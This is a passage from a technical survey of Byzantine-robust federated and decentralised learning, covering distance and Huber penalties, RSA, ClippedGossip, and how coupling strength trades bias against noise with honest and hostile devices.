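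The same holds for models with many parameters. Suppose h honest neighbours have models within a distance r of some point c, and f attackers send anything. At a distance D from c, with D larger than r, each honest neighbour pulls towards c with a force of at least √(1 − r²/D²), and the attackers can oppose this with a total force of at most f. These forces can balance only if

D ≤ r h / √(h² − f²).

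With nine honest neighbours and one attacker, the geometric median lies within 1.01r of c. With five honest neighbours and four attackers, this bound rises to 1.67r, and it grows without limit as the number of attackers f approaches the number of honest neighbours h.

The main example of a device without data is the server at the centre of a star. Each honest client keeps its own anchor and has only one edge, to the server, so its model stays within λ/σ of the one it would have trained alone, even if hostile clients outnumber honest ones and take over the server's model.

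### RSA puts the penalty on a star

Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *RSA*, brought the distance penalty to federated learning with a server. The name stands for Byzantine-robust stochastic aggregation. In each round the clients send their models to the server and the server sends back its own. Client i then takes a gradient step on a random batch of its data, plus a step of fixed size towards the server's model x₀:

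new xᵢ = xᵢ − η [ ∇F(xᵢ) + λ sign(xᵢ − x₀) ].

The server moves x₀ in the same way, with one sign term per client and the gradient of a small regularisation term f₀ instead of a data loss. The main version of RSA uses the ℓ₁ distance, which sums the absolute differences of all parameters, so the sign function applies to each parameter separately. One hostile client can therefore change each server parameter by at most ηλ per round.

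Values of λ for different distances are not comparable. With p parameters, an attacker's pull can be as large as λ√p in length under the ℓ₁ distance, but only λ under the ordinary Euclidean distance. In one test, Li and colleagues got similar accuracy with λ set to 0.07 for the ℓ₁ distance and 1.2 for the Euclidean distance.

The analysis assumes strongly convex losses, gradients that change at a limited rate, and bounded noise from the random batches. If λ is at least as large as the largest gradient of any honest client's loss at the ideal shared model, measured in the norm that matches the penalty, then that model is the exact solution of the penalised problem. For any λ, training with q hostile clients ends within a distance of order λq of the solution to the penalised problem among honest clients, as in the mean example. This second result doesn't require the clients' models to merge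 into one, so it also applies to personal models.

A star needs a larger λ than a complete graph to merge the clients, but each attacker has only one edge. If nine clients' means run from −1 to 1 and average zero, λ = 1.125 keeps the clients merged despite one attacker, which can shift them by at most λ/9 = 0.125. This shift is smaller than on the complete graph, although λ is five times as large.

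Li and colleagues trained softmax regression on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 20 clients, of which 4 or 8 were Byzantine. They compared RSA with plain averaging of gradients and three robust ways to combine them: the geometric median, the median of each coordinate, and Krum, which picks the one gradient closest to its nearest neighbours.

- When the hostile clients sent vectors with every entry equal to 100, RSA and the geometric median stayed close to training without attackers, with 4 or with 8 hostile clients.
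- When they reversed the sign of the correct message and multiplied it by 4, plain averaging failed. RSA, the geometric median and the coordinate median performed about equally well.
- When they sent random noise with a standard deviation of 10,000, RSA and the geometric median did better than the coordinate median and Krum.

The most informative test gave each pair of clients images of a single digit, so honest clients differed sharply. The hostile clients all copied the message of one honest client. With 4 hostile clients, two digits vanished from the training data and the best possible accuracy was about 0.8. Krum failed, and RSA did better than both medians. With 8, the best possible accuracy was about 0.6, and only RSA came near it, while Krum and both medians failed. Each hostile message was plausible on its own, but the number of them harmed the other rules. RSA gives each copy the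 same limited influence, which the honest clients' own losses can counteract.

The attack with equal entries is weak evidence that the penalty limits an attacker, because adding one constant to every parameter leaves the predictions of softmax regression unchanged, and plain averaging also stayed accurate under it. Li and colleagues chose λ separately for different attacks, such as 0.07 against 4 sign-flipping clients and 0.01 against 8. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't do this. They also measured the accuracy of the server's model on a common test set, so the results don't show how well the clients' personal models performed on their own data.

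### From the star to any connected graph

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization over Static and Time-Varying Networks* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2020) removes the server. Each device takes a gradient step on its own data and adds a sign term for every neighbour. The theory again requires strongly convex losses, and it requires the graph to stay connected when all attackers are removed.

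Their merging threshold is √(h/λ₂) times the largest absolute value of any entry in any honest device's gradient at the shared solution, where λ₂ is the connectivity of the honest graph with edges of weight 1. The formula shows how poor connections raise the λ needed for agreement, but it can give a value far higher than necessary. For the nine devices with means between −1 and 1 on a complete graph, λ₂ is 9 and the formula gives λ = 1, although 0.222 is enough. With λ = 1, one attacker could shift the models by up to 1.

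The squared error due to attackers is at most of order p λ² Σᵢ bᵢ², where bᵢ is again the number of hostile neighbours of device i. This has the same form as the bound from strong convexity, with an extra factor p for the ℓ₁ distance. The theory also covers graphs whose edges appear and disappear, as long as the edges that keep reappearing connect the honest devices. The bound for that case also includes a term for honest neighbours, so it stays above zero even without attackers.

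Peng and colleagues tested this 2020 method on MNIST with softmax regression and 30 devices, in a random graph that connected each pair with probability 0.7. Three devices were Byzantine in most tests. In one attack designed for graphs, a device's hostile neighbours chose their messages so that everything the device received added up to zero. Ordinary decentralised training failed under this attack, while the total variation method and two methods based on trimming extreme values withstood it. The total variation method was the most accurate of the three against constant vectors of 100 and against sign flipping.

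With one digit per group of three devices and six attackers that copied an honest device, the trimming methods did badly because nine devices in effect reported the same digit, and trimming favoured that apparent majority. The total variation method matched ordinary averaging, which does well in this test because copying an honest model is a mild attack. When each edge was active in only 1% or 0.5% of rounds, accuracy stayed almost the same as on the fixed graph, but λ had to rise from 0.01 to 0.2 and 0.4 respectively.

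As in the RSA tests, the experimenters adjusted λ to suit the attack. They measured the accuracy of one randomly chosen honest device on images of all ten digits, so a good shared model again scores well.

### Losses that an attacker can overpower

The λf bound depends on a loss whose gradient keeps growing as the model moves away from the data. Squared error has this property, but the slope of the absolute error |wᵢ − yᵢ| never exceeds 1. If the attackers' combined pull λf is greater than 1, it outweighs the pull of each honest device's data, and the models follow the attackers' value however far away it is.

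This takes few attackers if λ is large. Ben-Ameur and colleagues tested median consensus with absolute-error losses, λ = 0.5 and only honest agents. At that setting, one stubborn agent linked to everyone would move the agreed value from the median to about the 75th percentile of the honest data. Three such agents, for which λf = 1.5, could move all the others to any value, however many others there were. In general, a loss whose gradient never exceeds G in length gives no protection once λf is greater than G. The same bounded slope makes absolute error robust to a few bad labels in a device's own data, so a loss chosen for that robustness leaves the device more exposed to attacking neighbours.

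Softmax regression has bounded gradients too, as long as the inputs are bounded. In 2020, Peng, Li and Ling added the regularisation term 0.005‖w‖² to every device's loss, which makes the loss strongly convex, but only with σ = 0.01. If a border pixel is blank in every training image, only this term counteracts a pull on the pixel's coefficients. With λ = 0.01, three attackers linked to every device could push each of these coefficients to 3 × 0.01/0.01 = 3 and use a bright dot at that pixel as a backdoor trigger. The distance penalty does limit the damage in such directions, but the limit is too high to be useful.

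The RSA server is in a similar position, because its only anchor in the tests was f₀, with the same coefficient of 0.01. At λ = 0.07, if hostile clients outnumbered honest ones by one, they could push each server parameter as far as 0.07/0.01 = 7. The theorem would still hold, because it guarantees a finite error but not a good model.

### Huber penalties clip the differences

A Huber penalty combines the two shapes. It is quadratic for differences up to a threshold T and grows in a straight line beyond it. Scaled to match the squared penalty α‖u‖², it equals α‖u‖² for ‖u‖ ≤ T and α(2T‖u‖ − T²) for larger differences. Its gradient is

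2α clip(u, T),

where clip leaves a vector alone if its length is at most T and otherwise shortens it to length T. A gradient step on the whole objective is therefore the ordinary training step for the squared penalty with every difference clipped:

new wᵢ = wᵢ − η [ ∇Lᵢ(wᵢ) + 2α Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ clip(wᵢ − wⱼ, T) ].

In the first worked example, a false message of 1,014 moved a device's model from 10 to 110.4 under the squared penalty, instead of to 10.4. With T = 5, the same message moves it only to 10.5.

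On edges of weight 1, each attacker now pulls with a force of at most 2αT, which replaces λ in the bound on the honest average. Setting α = 0.95 and T = 0.12 reduces the spread of the nine honest devices from 2 to 0.11 and limits one attacker's effect to 0.228, both close to the figures for the distance penalty. The honest models no longer merge exactly, but a lie of 0.1 moves them by only 0.066, as under the squared penalty.

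The threshold T has to be about as large as the differences between honest models. If T is much smaller, the penalty acts like plain distance, and if it is much larger, an attacker can gain more influence by sending a model far from the honest ones. Zhao, Yu and Wan (2024), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, analyse this choice for a server that combines gradients for one shared model. A very large T gives the mean of the gradients and a very small T their geometric median. In between, the server computes a weighted average in which a gradient at distance D from the current centre gets the weight min(1, T/D). Their theory sets T by the sampling noise in honest gradients, so the server needn't know how many clients are hostile. Clients with more data get a smaller T, since their gradients should be more accurate. The error grows without limit as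 the hostile fraction approaches one half, because the server has no data of its own. The theory allows for only moderate differences between clients. Larger differences would require a larger T, which would give attackers more influence.

### ClippedGossip and the choice of threshold

The best-known use of clipping on general graphs comes from He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*. After a gradient step on its own data, each device updates its model by

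new wᵢ = wᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ clip(wⱼ − wᵢ, τᵢ).

This is a gradient step on a Huber penalty alone, with the mixing weight Wᵢⱼ in place of 2ηαAᵢⱼ and the clipping radius τᵢ in place of T. Unlike 2ηαAᵢⱼ, Wᵢⱼ doesn't shrink with the step size η, so one neighbour's pull relative to the local loss can reach Wᵢⱼτᵢ/η. With a fixed radius, smaller training steps would therefore make attackers stronger. The theory avoids this by tying the radius to the differences between honest neighbours' models, which shrink as training converges.

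He and colleagues prove convergence for non-convex losses, which neither RSA nor the total variation method covers. Their bound on the squared gradient of the honest devices' average loss is of order δ_max ζ²/γ², where δ_max is the largest share of hostile weight at any honest device, ζ measures heterogeneity and γ measures how well the honest graph is connected. The bound holds if δ_max is small compared with γ². The theorem is about training one shared model, so it doesn't apply to devices that should keep different models. He and colleagues also criticise the total variation method because its proven convergence rate is slower than that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a single machine.

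The experiments used a small-world graph with ten honest devices and a torus with nine. Each network also had two attackers, and the data differed across devices. The four attacks were label flipping, bit flipping and two from research on defeating robust aggregation. Of those two, "A little is enough" hides a consistent bias within the normal variation of honest messages, and inner product manipulation tries to turn the combined update against the true gradient. ClippedGossip did best throughout, with the geometric median second. "A little is enough" is the most relevant of these attacks, because a cap on the pull gives no protection against messages that are only slightly false.

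Choosing the radius is the weak point of the method. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, point out that the radius in the convergence proof depends on the distances to honest neighbours and the weight of hostile ones. A device can't compute it without knowing which neighbours are honest. In practice, He and colleagues set the radius from the distances to a device's closest neighbours. They report that this worked in all their tests and that small changes in the radius made little difference, but the convergence proof doesn't cover this rule. Gaucher and colleagues derive rules that devices can compute, though some need coordination across the network. Their guarantees are for averaging fixed numbers, and they leave general convex losses as an open problem.

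### Personal models with non-smooth penalties

Most of this work is about recovering one shared model. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Personalized Federated Learning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) instead has clients train personal models with the help of a global model. The server combines their messages with a Huber-based rule whose threshold adapts during training. Clients communicate only in randomly chosen rounds and may take several local steps in between. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for non-convex losses, with an error that depends on the attacks, the random communication and the noise in the gradients. They also report better results than existing methods in training neural networks under attack. The server does the clipping, so these results apply to a star network and don't show how Huber penalties perform on the edges of a general graph.

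Zgheib, Calatroni and colleagues (2025) work with personal models on general graphs in *A non-smooth regularization framework for learning over multitask graphs*. They want neighbouring models to agree in most parameters and differ in a few. In their example, hospitals in two regions may give age the same weight in predicting heart disease but weight cholesterol differently. Each device takes a gradient step on its own data and then solves a small optimisation problem that balances the result against its neighbours' models. For strongly convex losses and convex penalties, the models converge to within some distance of the optimum, and this distance shrinks as the step size does.

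The framework does not model attackers. Its agents all follow the algorithm, and the only disturbance in the theory is noise in their gradients. Its three main penalties would behave differently under attack. The ℓ₁ penalty has the capped pull described above. The elastic net adds a squared term to it, so the pull again grows as the attacker's value moves further away, and the breakdown point is again zero. The ℓ₀ penalty adds a fixed amount for each parameter in which two neighbours differ, whatever the size of the difference. A distant attacker's value therefore exerts no pull, but a close one can make a device copy it exactly.

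A truncated quadratic also ignores distant messages, because it is flat beyond its threshold. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) uses such a loss to combine clients' messages at a server and claims that the error depends optimally on the fraction of hostile clients. On a graph of personal models, this loss would also cut off honest neighbours with unusual data, whereas the distance and Huber penalties always let them have some influence.

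## How does coupling strength affect accuracy when every device is honest?

Every graph penalty pulls honest devices' models together. This reduces the error from each device's small sample but adds error where the devices' true models differ. The best coupling strength depends on which of these errors is larger.

### Noise and bias on a complete graph

Return to the mean example with a squared penalty. Device i wants to know its true mean θᵢ, but its records average yᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ, where the sampling error eᵢ has mean zero and variance v. The true means vary between devices with variance τ², and all these quantities are independent. On a complete graph of N devices with edges of weight 1, the optimum is

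wᵢ = (1 − a) yᵢ + a ȳ, where a = 2αN / (1 + 2αN)

and ȳ is the average of all the yᵢ. Each device moves a fraction a of the way from its own data to the overall average, which statisticians call shrinkage. The error of the model is then

wᵢ − θᵢ = a(θ̄ − θᵢ) + (1 − a)eᵢ + aē.

The term with θ̄ − θᵢ is bias, because more records would not reduce it. The other two terms are noise. Squaring and taking expectations gives

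a²τ²(1 − 1/N) + v[(1 − a)²(1 − 1/N) + 1/N].

The part v/N remains at every a, since coupling can't remove the noise in the overall average. The sum is smallest at

a = v / (v + τ²), or equivalently α = v / (2Nτ²).

With a server, where each pair of clients in effect shares an edge of weight 1/N, the best α is v/(2τ²).

The table shows the case N = 10, v = 1 and τ² = 0.25.

| α | a | Bias part | Noise part | Expected squared error |
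| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.006 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.056 | 0.325 | 0.381 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.144 | 0.136 | 0.280 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.204 | 0.102 | 0.306 |
| α → ∞ | 1 | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.325 |

Most of the gain comes at small values of α. An α of 0.01, a twentieth of the best value, removes more than a quarter of the error, because the noise falls in proportion to a while the bias grows only with a². The error curve is flat near the optimum, so halving α from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the error by only 0.02. A designer who has another reason to prefer weak coupling, such as a possible attacker, can therefore use it with little loss of accuracy.

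### How much there is to gain

At the best a, coupling reduces the error of a device training alone by a fraction (1 − 1/N) v/(v + τ²), which is 72% in the table. This fraction shrinks as the devices collect more data. With four times as many records per device, v is 0.25. Training alone and sharing one model then both give an error of 0.25, and the best coupling gives 0.1375. With a hundred times as many records, a device alone has an error of 0.01, the best coupling lowers it only to about 0.0097, and a shared model has an error of 0.226.

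Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, derived the same error formula and extended it to linear regression and to devices with different numbers of records. They proved that a device that can choose its own a always does best with a above zero, however much data it has. By contrast, when all devices have the same number of records, a single shared model beats training alone only if v exceeds τ².

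This is more complicated when devices hold different amounts of data. In one of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, three devices have 30 records each, v is 0.333 and τ² is 1. Mixing with the average lowers each device's error from 0.333 to 0.278. When a fourth device with 300 records joins, the small devices' error rises to 0.280, even though its own mean is much more precise than theirs. The average counts every record equally, so about three quarters of it now comes from the large device, whose true mean may be unusual. If each device can weight every other device separately, the small devices' error falls to 0.269. On a graph, these separate weights correspond to edge weights, and a single α can't replace them.

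### Is intermediate coupling worth the trouble?

For general losses there is a theorem that appears to make intermediate coupling unnecessary. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, considered smooth, strongly convex losses and N devices with about n records each. Let R measure how far the devices' true models lie from their average. Up to constant factors, no method can guarantee an error below

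1/(nN) + min(R², 1/n),

and one of the two extremes always reaches this rate: a shared model if R² is below about 1/n, and separate training if it is above. A designer who doesn't know R can train both ways and keep whichever has the lower test error.

In the mean example, the best possible error is v/N + (1 − 1/N) vτ²/(v + τ²), and vτ²/(v + τ²) always lies between min(v, τ²)/2 and min(v, τ²). Intermediate coupling therefore has the same rate as the better extreme, but a smaller constant factor can reduce its error by a fraction of up to (1 − 1/N)/2. The largest reduction occurs when v = τ², and is 45% for ten devices. Chen and colleagues themselves note that more elaborate methods may do better in practice.

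*Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2024) proves that a squared penalty towards a server's model reaches the same rate if the coupling strength suits R. With the paper's algorithm, strong coupling not only adds bias but also needs more rounds of communication than weak coupling, by a factor of up to the condition number of the losses (the ratio of their largest to their smallest curvature). Total computation stays about the same.

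Their simulations showed the same trade-off, with stronger coupling giving the lower final error when the true models were close together and weaker coupling giving it when they were far apart. They also trained image classifiers under low heterogeneity, where theory favours sharing. In four of the five tests, a single shared model was more accurate than their method at any of three coupling strengths. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, accuracy was 62% when each device trained alone, 61%, 67% and 73% as the coupling increased, and 80% with one shared model. The slight drop in accuracy at the weakest coupling could not happen in the mean example, but a convolutional network has a non-convex loss function.

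### Which differences a graph smooths away

On other graphs, the error depends on how the true models are arranged. The eigenvectors of the Laplacian are patterns of values over the devices, and any set of means is a sum of such patterns. Coupling multiplies the part with eigenvalue λₖ by 1/(1 + 2αλₖ). If tₖ is the size of that part in the true means, the expected squared error, summed over all devices, is

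Σₖ [ (2αλₖ/(1 + 2αλₖ))² tₖ² + v/(1 + 2αλₖ)² ].

*Multi-Task Learning with Covariate-Overlap Regularization* (2025) derives a split of the same form for regression. The noise depends only on the eigenvalues, whereas the bias also depends on which patterns the true means contain. Coupling preserves patterns that change little between neighbours, which have small eigenvalues, and mostly removes patterns that alternate along the edges, which have large ones.

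*Learning over Multitask Graphs* (2018) also concludes, for more general losses, that bias generally grows with coupling strength, at a rate that depends on how smoothly the true models vary over the graph. In *Multitask learning over graphs*, Nassif, Vlaski and colleagues (2020) give an example where smoothness is plausible. In it, 139 weather stations across the United States each learn to predict rain, and stations that are closer together have stronger edges between them.

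In a cycle of six devices, three with true mean 1 and three with true mean −1, coupling at α = 0.1 adds an average squared bias of 0.047 if devices with the same mean are grouped together, and 0.198 if the two kinds alternate. The noise and λ₂ are the same in both arrangements because the underlying graph is the same. Good connectivity therefore does not show that the edges join devices with similar means.

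### Exact error curves for linear classifiers

Schnoor, Tiomoko and Jung worked out the whole curve of error against α for a more realistic task. Each device has records in two classes, labelled 1 and −1. The features are Gaussian with mean μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other, and with covariance Σᵢ in both. The device fits the labels by least squares, with the squared graph penalty, and classifies a new record by the sign of the prediction. Since the prediction is Gaussian too, the device's error rate is exactly

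Φ( −μᵢᵀwᵢ / √(wᵢᵀΣᵢwᵢ) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The numerator is the signal and the denominator the noise.

Accuracy is hard to analyse because wᵢ depends on the random training data of every device. Schnoor and colleagues remove this difficulty by letting the numbers of features p and records nᵢ grow together, at a fixed ratio c = p/nᵢ below 1, while the number of devices stays fixed. In this proportional regime the models never become exact, but their error rate becomes predictable. Two independent training sets give almost the same error rate, with fluctuations of order 1/√p for every α and every graph.

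If all devices have the same distribution and equally many records, coupling adds no bias. The error then depends on α only through a noise term, and its limits have simple formulas. With γ = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ measuring how well separated the classes are, a device alone has the error rate

Φ( −γ√(1 − c) / √(γ + c) ),

and on a connected graph α → ∞ replaces c by c/N, as if each device had everyone's records. Take six devices with 150 records each, 60 features and γ = 1, which is the setting of their first simulation. The formula gives an error rate of 25.6% alone and 17.5% with full coupling, while a perfect classifier would have 15.9%. The graph determines how quickly the error falls as α rises, but any connected graph gets to 17.5% in the end.

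If the distributions differ between devices, each device's prediction has a systematic part mᵢ and a noise part. The coupling pulls mᵢ away from the device's own best coefficients unless the best coefficients agree across each connected component, which can happen even when the data look different. The noise part is the ordinary sampling noise plus a non-negative amount caused by the mismatch. Differences between devices can therefore add both bias and noise here, whereas in the mean example they add only bias.

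A simulated chain of three devices shows both effects. Each device had 200 records with 80 features, and neighbouring devices' class means pointed in partly opposite directions. Even so, average error was lowest at an intermediate α. Just above that value, the noise was still falling, but the signal fell faster, so the error rose. At still larger α, the noise also began to rise.

In another simulation, the arrangement of devices again affected accuracy when connectivity was equal. Schnoor and colleagues placed six devices with two kinds of task in a cycle, once grouped by task, so that two edges joined unlike devices, and once alternating, so that all six did. Both cycles had the same Laplacian eigenvalues, but the grouped one had lower errors and benefited from stronger coupling. They repeated the comparison with real images of the handwritten digits 3 and 5, upright on three devices and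 rotated 90 degrees on the others. Devices training alone had an error rate of 11.0%. The best α lowered this to 10.3% on the alternating cycle and 8.9% on the grouped one.

### Fifty-five tests on real data

The theory assumes Gaussian features, so Schnoor and colleagues tested it in 55 settings on five datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10), smartphone recordings of human activity (HAR) and census incomes (Adult). In some settings they split the data at random. In others they rotated the images by a different angle on each device, gave each device a different mixture of classes, or used natural groups such as individual phone users. Each setting had 5 to 30 devices, and all the tasks had two classes.

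In every setting, the best α on the grid beat training alone. An almost fully shared model (α = 10) did worse than training alone in 14 settings. The best α was chosen by its test error, which slightly overstates its advantage.

The predicted error rates were roughly right. In the median setting, the largest gap between predicted and measured error over all values of α was 2.3 percentage points. Much of the gap comes from the shape of the real data's distribution, since results on Gaussian samples with the same means and covariances followed the theory closely. Such gaps hardly matter for choosing α if the predicted error is lowest near the best α. Using the α with the lowest predicted error gave a measured error 0.09 points above the lowest on the grid in the median setting, and 1.29 points above it in the worst, where 30 phone users had 30 records each. The chosen α matched the best one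 in 10 settings and was smaller in the other 45.

Those figures are somewhat optimistic, because the theory used means and covariances from a larger pool of data than the devices trained on. A separate test on six settings used only training data. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over 20 training draws.

| Setting | Alone | One shared model | Coupled, α by cross-validation | Coupled, α by theory | Coupled, best α in hindsight |
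| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, rotated | 10.97 | 18.43 | 8.47 | 8.37 | 8.29 |
| Fashion-MNIST, rotated | 22.32 | 21.88 | 17.90 | 17.86 | 17.73 |
| CIFAR-10, two related tasks | 17.35 | 12.19 | 11.64 | 11.81 | 11.45 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven class mixtures | 15.41 | 11.43 | 10.52 | 10.44 | 10.25 |
| HAR, groups of users | 20.77 | 14.85 | 14.37 | 14.39 | 13.91 |
| Adult, natural groups | 25.77 | 23.15 | 23.51 | 23.78 | 22.95 |

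Intermediate coupling helps most clearly on rotated MNIST, where it removes more than a fifth of the errors that devices make when they train alone. A shared model has to recognise digits at six angles with one set of coefficients, and it does much worse there than training alone. On Adult, where the groups are nearly alike, the shared model is best, but it leads cross-validated coupling by only 0.36 points. The two accuracies have 95% intervals of about ±0.2 and ±0.3. In the remaining settings, the shared model gives nearly all the available improvement over training alone, except on rotated Fashion-MNIST, where it barely helps.

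Coupling models along the chosen graph was not always the best way to personalise them. On rotated Fashion-MNIST, a complete graph, which pulls all models towards each other, gave an error of 17.35%. This was lower than the chosen graph's error even with the best α picked in hindsight. On rotated MNIST, the complete graph did worse than the chosen graph, with an error of 9.08%. The two datasets have the same six rotations but gave opposite results, so a plausible graph still needs to be compared with a plain server.

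All these results concern a squared penalty, linear models with more records than features, and honest devices. There is some evidence that an intermediate strength is also best in other settings. *Data-Driven Laplacian-Constrained Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) limits the differences between models by a threshold instead of a penalty, and in four of its five image-classification scenarios the best threshold was neither the smallest nor the largest. *Subgraph Federated Learning via Spectral Methods* (2025) applies Laplacian smoothing to citation graphs divided among clients. Its basic method did best at strengths of about 1 to 5 and worse at 0 and 100, although a variant was much less sensitive to the strength. A penalty on unsquared distance would give a different curve, because it makes models identical at a finite λ.

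### Choosing α from the devices' own data

In the mean example, the devices can estimate the best a directly. The variance of the yᵢ between devices has expected value v + τ², and the spread of the records within each device gives v. Dividing v by the between-device variance therefore estimates the best a, v/(v + τ²). With ten devices this estimate is rough, because a variance computed from ten Gaussian values has a standard error of nearly half its size, but accuracy changes little when a is somewhat off the optimum.

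Cross-validation can select α for any loss. Schnoor and colleagues used a five-fold version, in which each device divides its training records into five parts. For each candidate α, all devices train together on four parts, and each device measures its error on the fifth. The procedure repeats until each part has been left out once, then selects the α with the lowest average error over parts and devices. In the six settings of the table, this came within 0.17 to 0.56 points of the best α in hindsight.

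Recent methods use much the same procedure. *Geographically Regularized AUC-Maximizing Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) trains jointly across medical institutions, averages their validation scores at a server and keeps the best combination of penalty settings. *Robust and Sparse Personalized Federated Learning via Gamma-Divergence* (2026) also uses five folds within each client's data, and selects its robustness parameter along with the penalties. The procedure is slow because joint training must run once for every candidate setting in every fold, and it depends on devices reporting their scores honestly.

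The theoretical rule avoids the repeated training and did about as well as cross-validation in the table, but evaluating it requires the mean and covariance of every device's data. *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning via Multi-task Averaging of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Fermanian, Le Bars and Bellet, 2026) drops the common α. Each device minimises a weighted combination of all devices' losses and learns the weights from data, so the method can move between separate and shared training without prior knowledge of the heterogeneity. These weights resemble the separate weights that helped the small devices in Donahue and Kleinberg's example.

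A common α that is best on average can still be wrong for an unusual device. In the ten-device example at α = 0.2, a device whose true mean lies a distance D from the average of the true means has an expected squared error of 0.64D² + 0.136. Its expected squared error would be 1 if it trained alone, so coupling makes its estimate worse once D exceeds about 1.16, more than twice the standard deviation of 0.5 between devices. Average validation error will not reveal this, but the device can check by also training a separate model and comparing the two on held-out records. The comparison will be rough if the device has few records.

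## How strong should the coupling be when some devices are hostile?

The robustness chapter of Jung's book contains results that seem to favour both strong and weak coupling, but they are compatible because they describe different disturbances. Two error bounds for the squared penalty improve as αλ₂ grows. The one-step sensitivity factor, the only one of these results that concerns false messages, improves as α shrinks.

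### Bounds that point in opposite directions

Both bounds that favour strong coupling apply to linear models and least squares. Let Qᵢ be the matrix of average feature products at device i, λ_max the largest eigenvalue of any Qᵢ, and λ̄_min the smallest eigenvalue of their average, which must be positive. Suppose that errors εᵢ enter the labels of device i and move its model from ŵᵢ to w̃ᵢ. Jung's Proposition 8.1 states that on a connected graph

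Σᵢ ‖ŵᵢ − w̃ᵢ‖² ≤ C Σᵢ ‖εᵢ‖², where C = λ_max(1 + ρ²)² / [min(αλ₂ρ², λ̄_min/2)]² and ρ = λ̄_min/(4λ_max).

The total squared movement of the models is at most C times the total squared label error. C stops falling once αλ₂ρ² reaches λ̄_min/2.

The bound is infinite at α = 0 because it allows for devices with too few records to determine their own parameters. Coupling supplies the information they lack. The bound is less useful for devices that can learn alone. In the mean example with one record per device, all the eigenvalues are 1 and C never falls below about 4.5, even though separate training moves the models by exactly the label error, which corresponds to C = 1.

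The other bound concerns the error of the learned models rather than their movement. It assumes that one true parameter vector w* generated all the labels, apart from the errors εᵢ. The average w̄ of the learned models then satisfies

‖w̄ − w*‖² ≤ 2(λ_max + λ_max²/(αλ₂)) / (nλ̄_min²) · Σᵢ ‖εᵢ‖²/mᵢ,

where mᵢ is the number of records at device i. In words, the average model is close to the truth if the mean squared label errors are small, and stronger coupling tightens the guarantee down to a limit set by the features. The bound on the models' spread given earlier covers each model's distance from the average. If the devices really have different true models, the differences have to count as label errors. The sum on the right is then large at every α, and the bound doesn't show that the bias from coupling grows with α.

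The sensitivity factor, 1/(1 + σ/(2αdᵢ)), limits only the fraction of a disturbance in the neighbours' messages that gets through in one step, so it applies even when the devices don't share a true model or the label errors are large.

Strong coupling helps when every device has small, independent errors, because these largely cancel in the average, but it does harm when one device contributes a huge error, which the averaging spreads to all the others.

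### An attacker in the error formula

The formula for honest devices on a complete graph needs only one more term. Suppose that the data average of one device is wrong by Δ. The overall average then moves by Δ/N, and each honest model, which goes a fraction a of the way to the overall average, moves by aΔ/N. If Δ does not depend on the honest data, each honest device's expected squared error becomes

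a²τ²(1 − 1/N) + v[(1 − a)²(1 − 1/N) + 1/N] + a²Δ²/N².

It is smallest at

a = v / (v + τ² + Δ²/(N(N − 1))),

so the attack has the same effect on the best a as extra heterogeneity between the devices. The table continues the example with N = 10, v = 1 and τ² = 0.25, in which a device alone has an error of 1.

| Δ | Error at a = 0.8 | Error of shared model | Best a | Best α | Error at best a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
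| 0 | 0.28 | 0.325 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.415 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.325 | 0.42 | 0.037 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 6.04 | 9.325 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 64.3 | 100.3 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.99 |

At Δ = 10, the shared model is worse than training alone. The old optimum, a = 0.8, still helps slightly, but reducing a to 0.42 lowers the error to 0.62. For larger Δ, the best error approaches 1 because the devices hardly collaborate.

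Lowering α in advance increases the error if no attack comes, from 0.28 to 0.44 at α = 0.42. The protection is also limited, because once Δ exceeds about 17.7, the honest devices would do better alone. With a squared penalty, honest devices can therefore defend themselves only by collaborating less, and since the penalty's breakdown point is zero, no α above zero is low enough for every attack.

Coupling should be even weaker against false messages than against poisoned data. If the tenth device sends a fixed value 10 above the overall mean, the same kind of calculation gives a best α of about 0.018, with an error of 0.72. This α is half the best value for poisoned data with Δ = 10.

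### Robust aggregation and partial collaboration

A defender can also limit the lie itself and then decide how much to rely on the result. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, analyse this combination. They call the fraction a the collaboration level. Client i tries to minimise

(1 − a) Lᵢ(w) + a L_H(w),

where L_H is the average loss of the honest clients. At a = 0 the client trains alone, and at a = 1 all honest clients want the same model. This objective mixes losses instead of penalising distances between models, but for mean estimation the two approaches lead to the same kind of estimate.

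Clients can't compute L_H because they don't know who is honest, so they have to approximate the honest average with a robust aggregation rule. Allouah and colleagues assume that at most f of the n clients are hostile, with f below n/2, and that the rule has a robustness coefficient κ. This means that for any group of n − f inputs, the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's average is at most κ times the group's variance. Plain averaging has no finite κ when f is above zero. Good rules reach a κ of order f/n.

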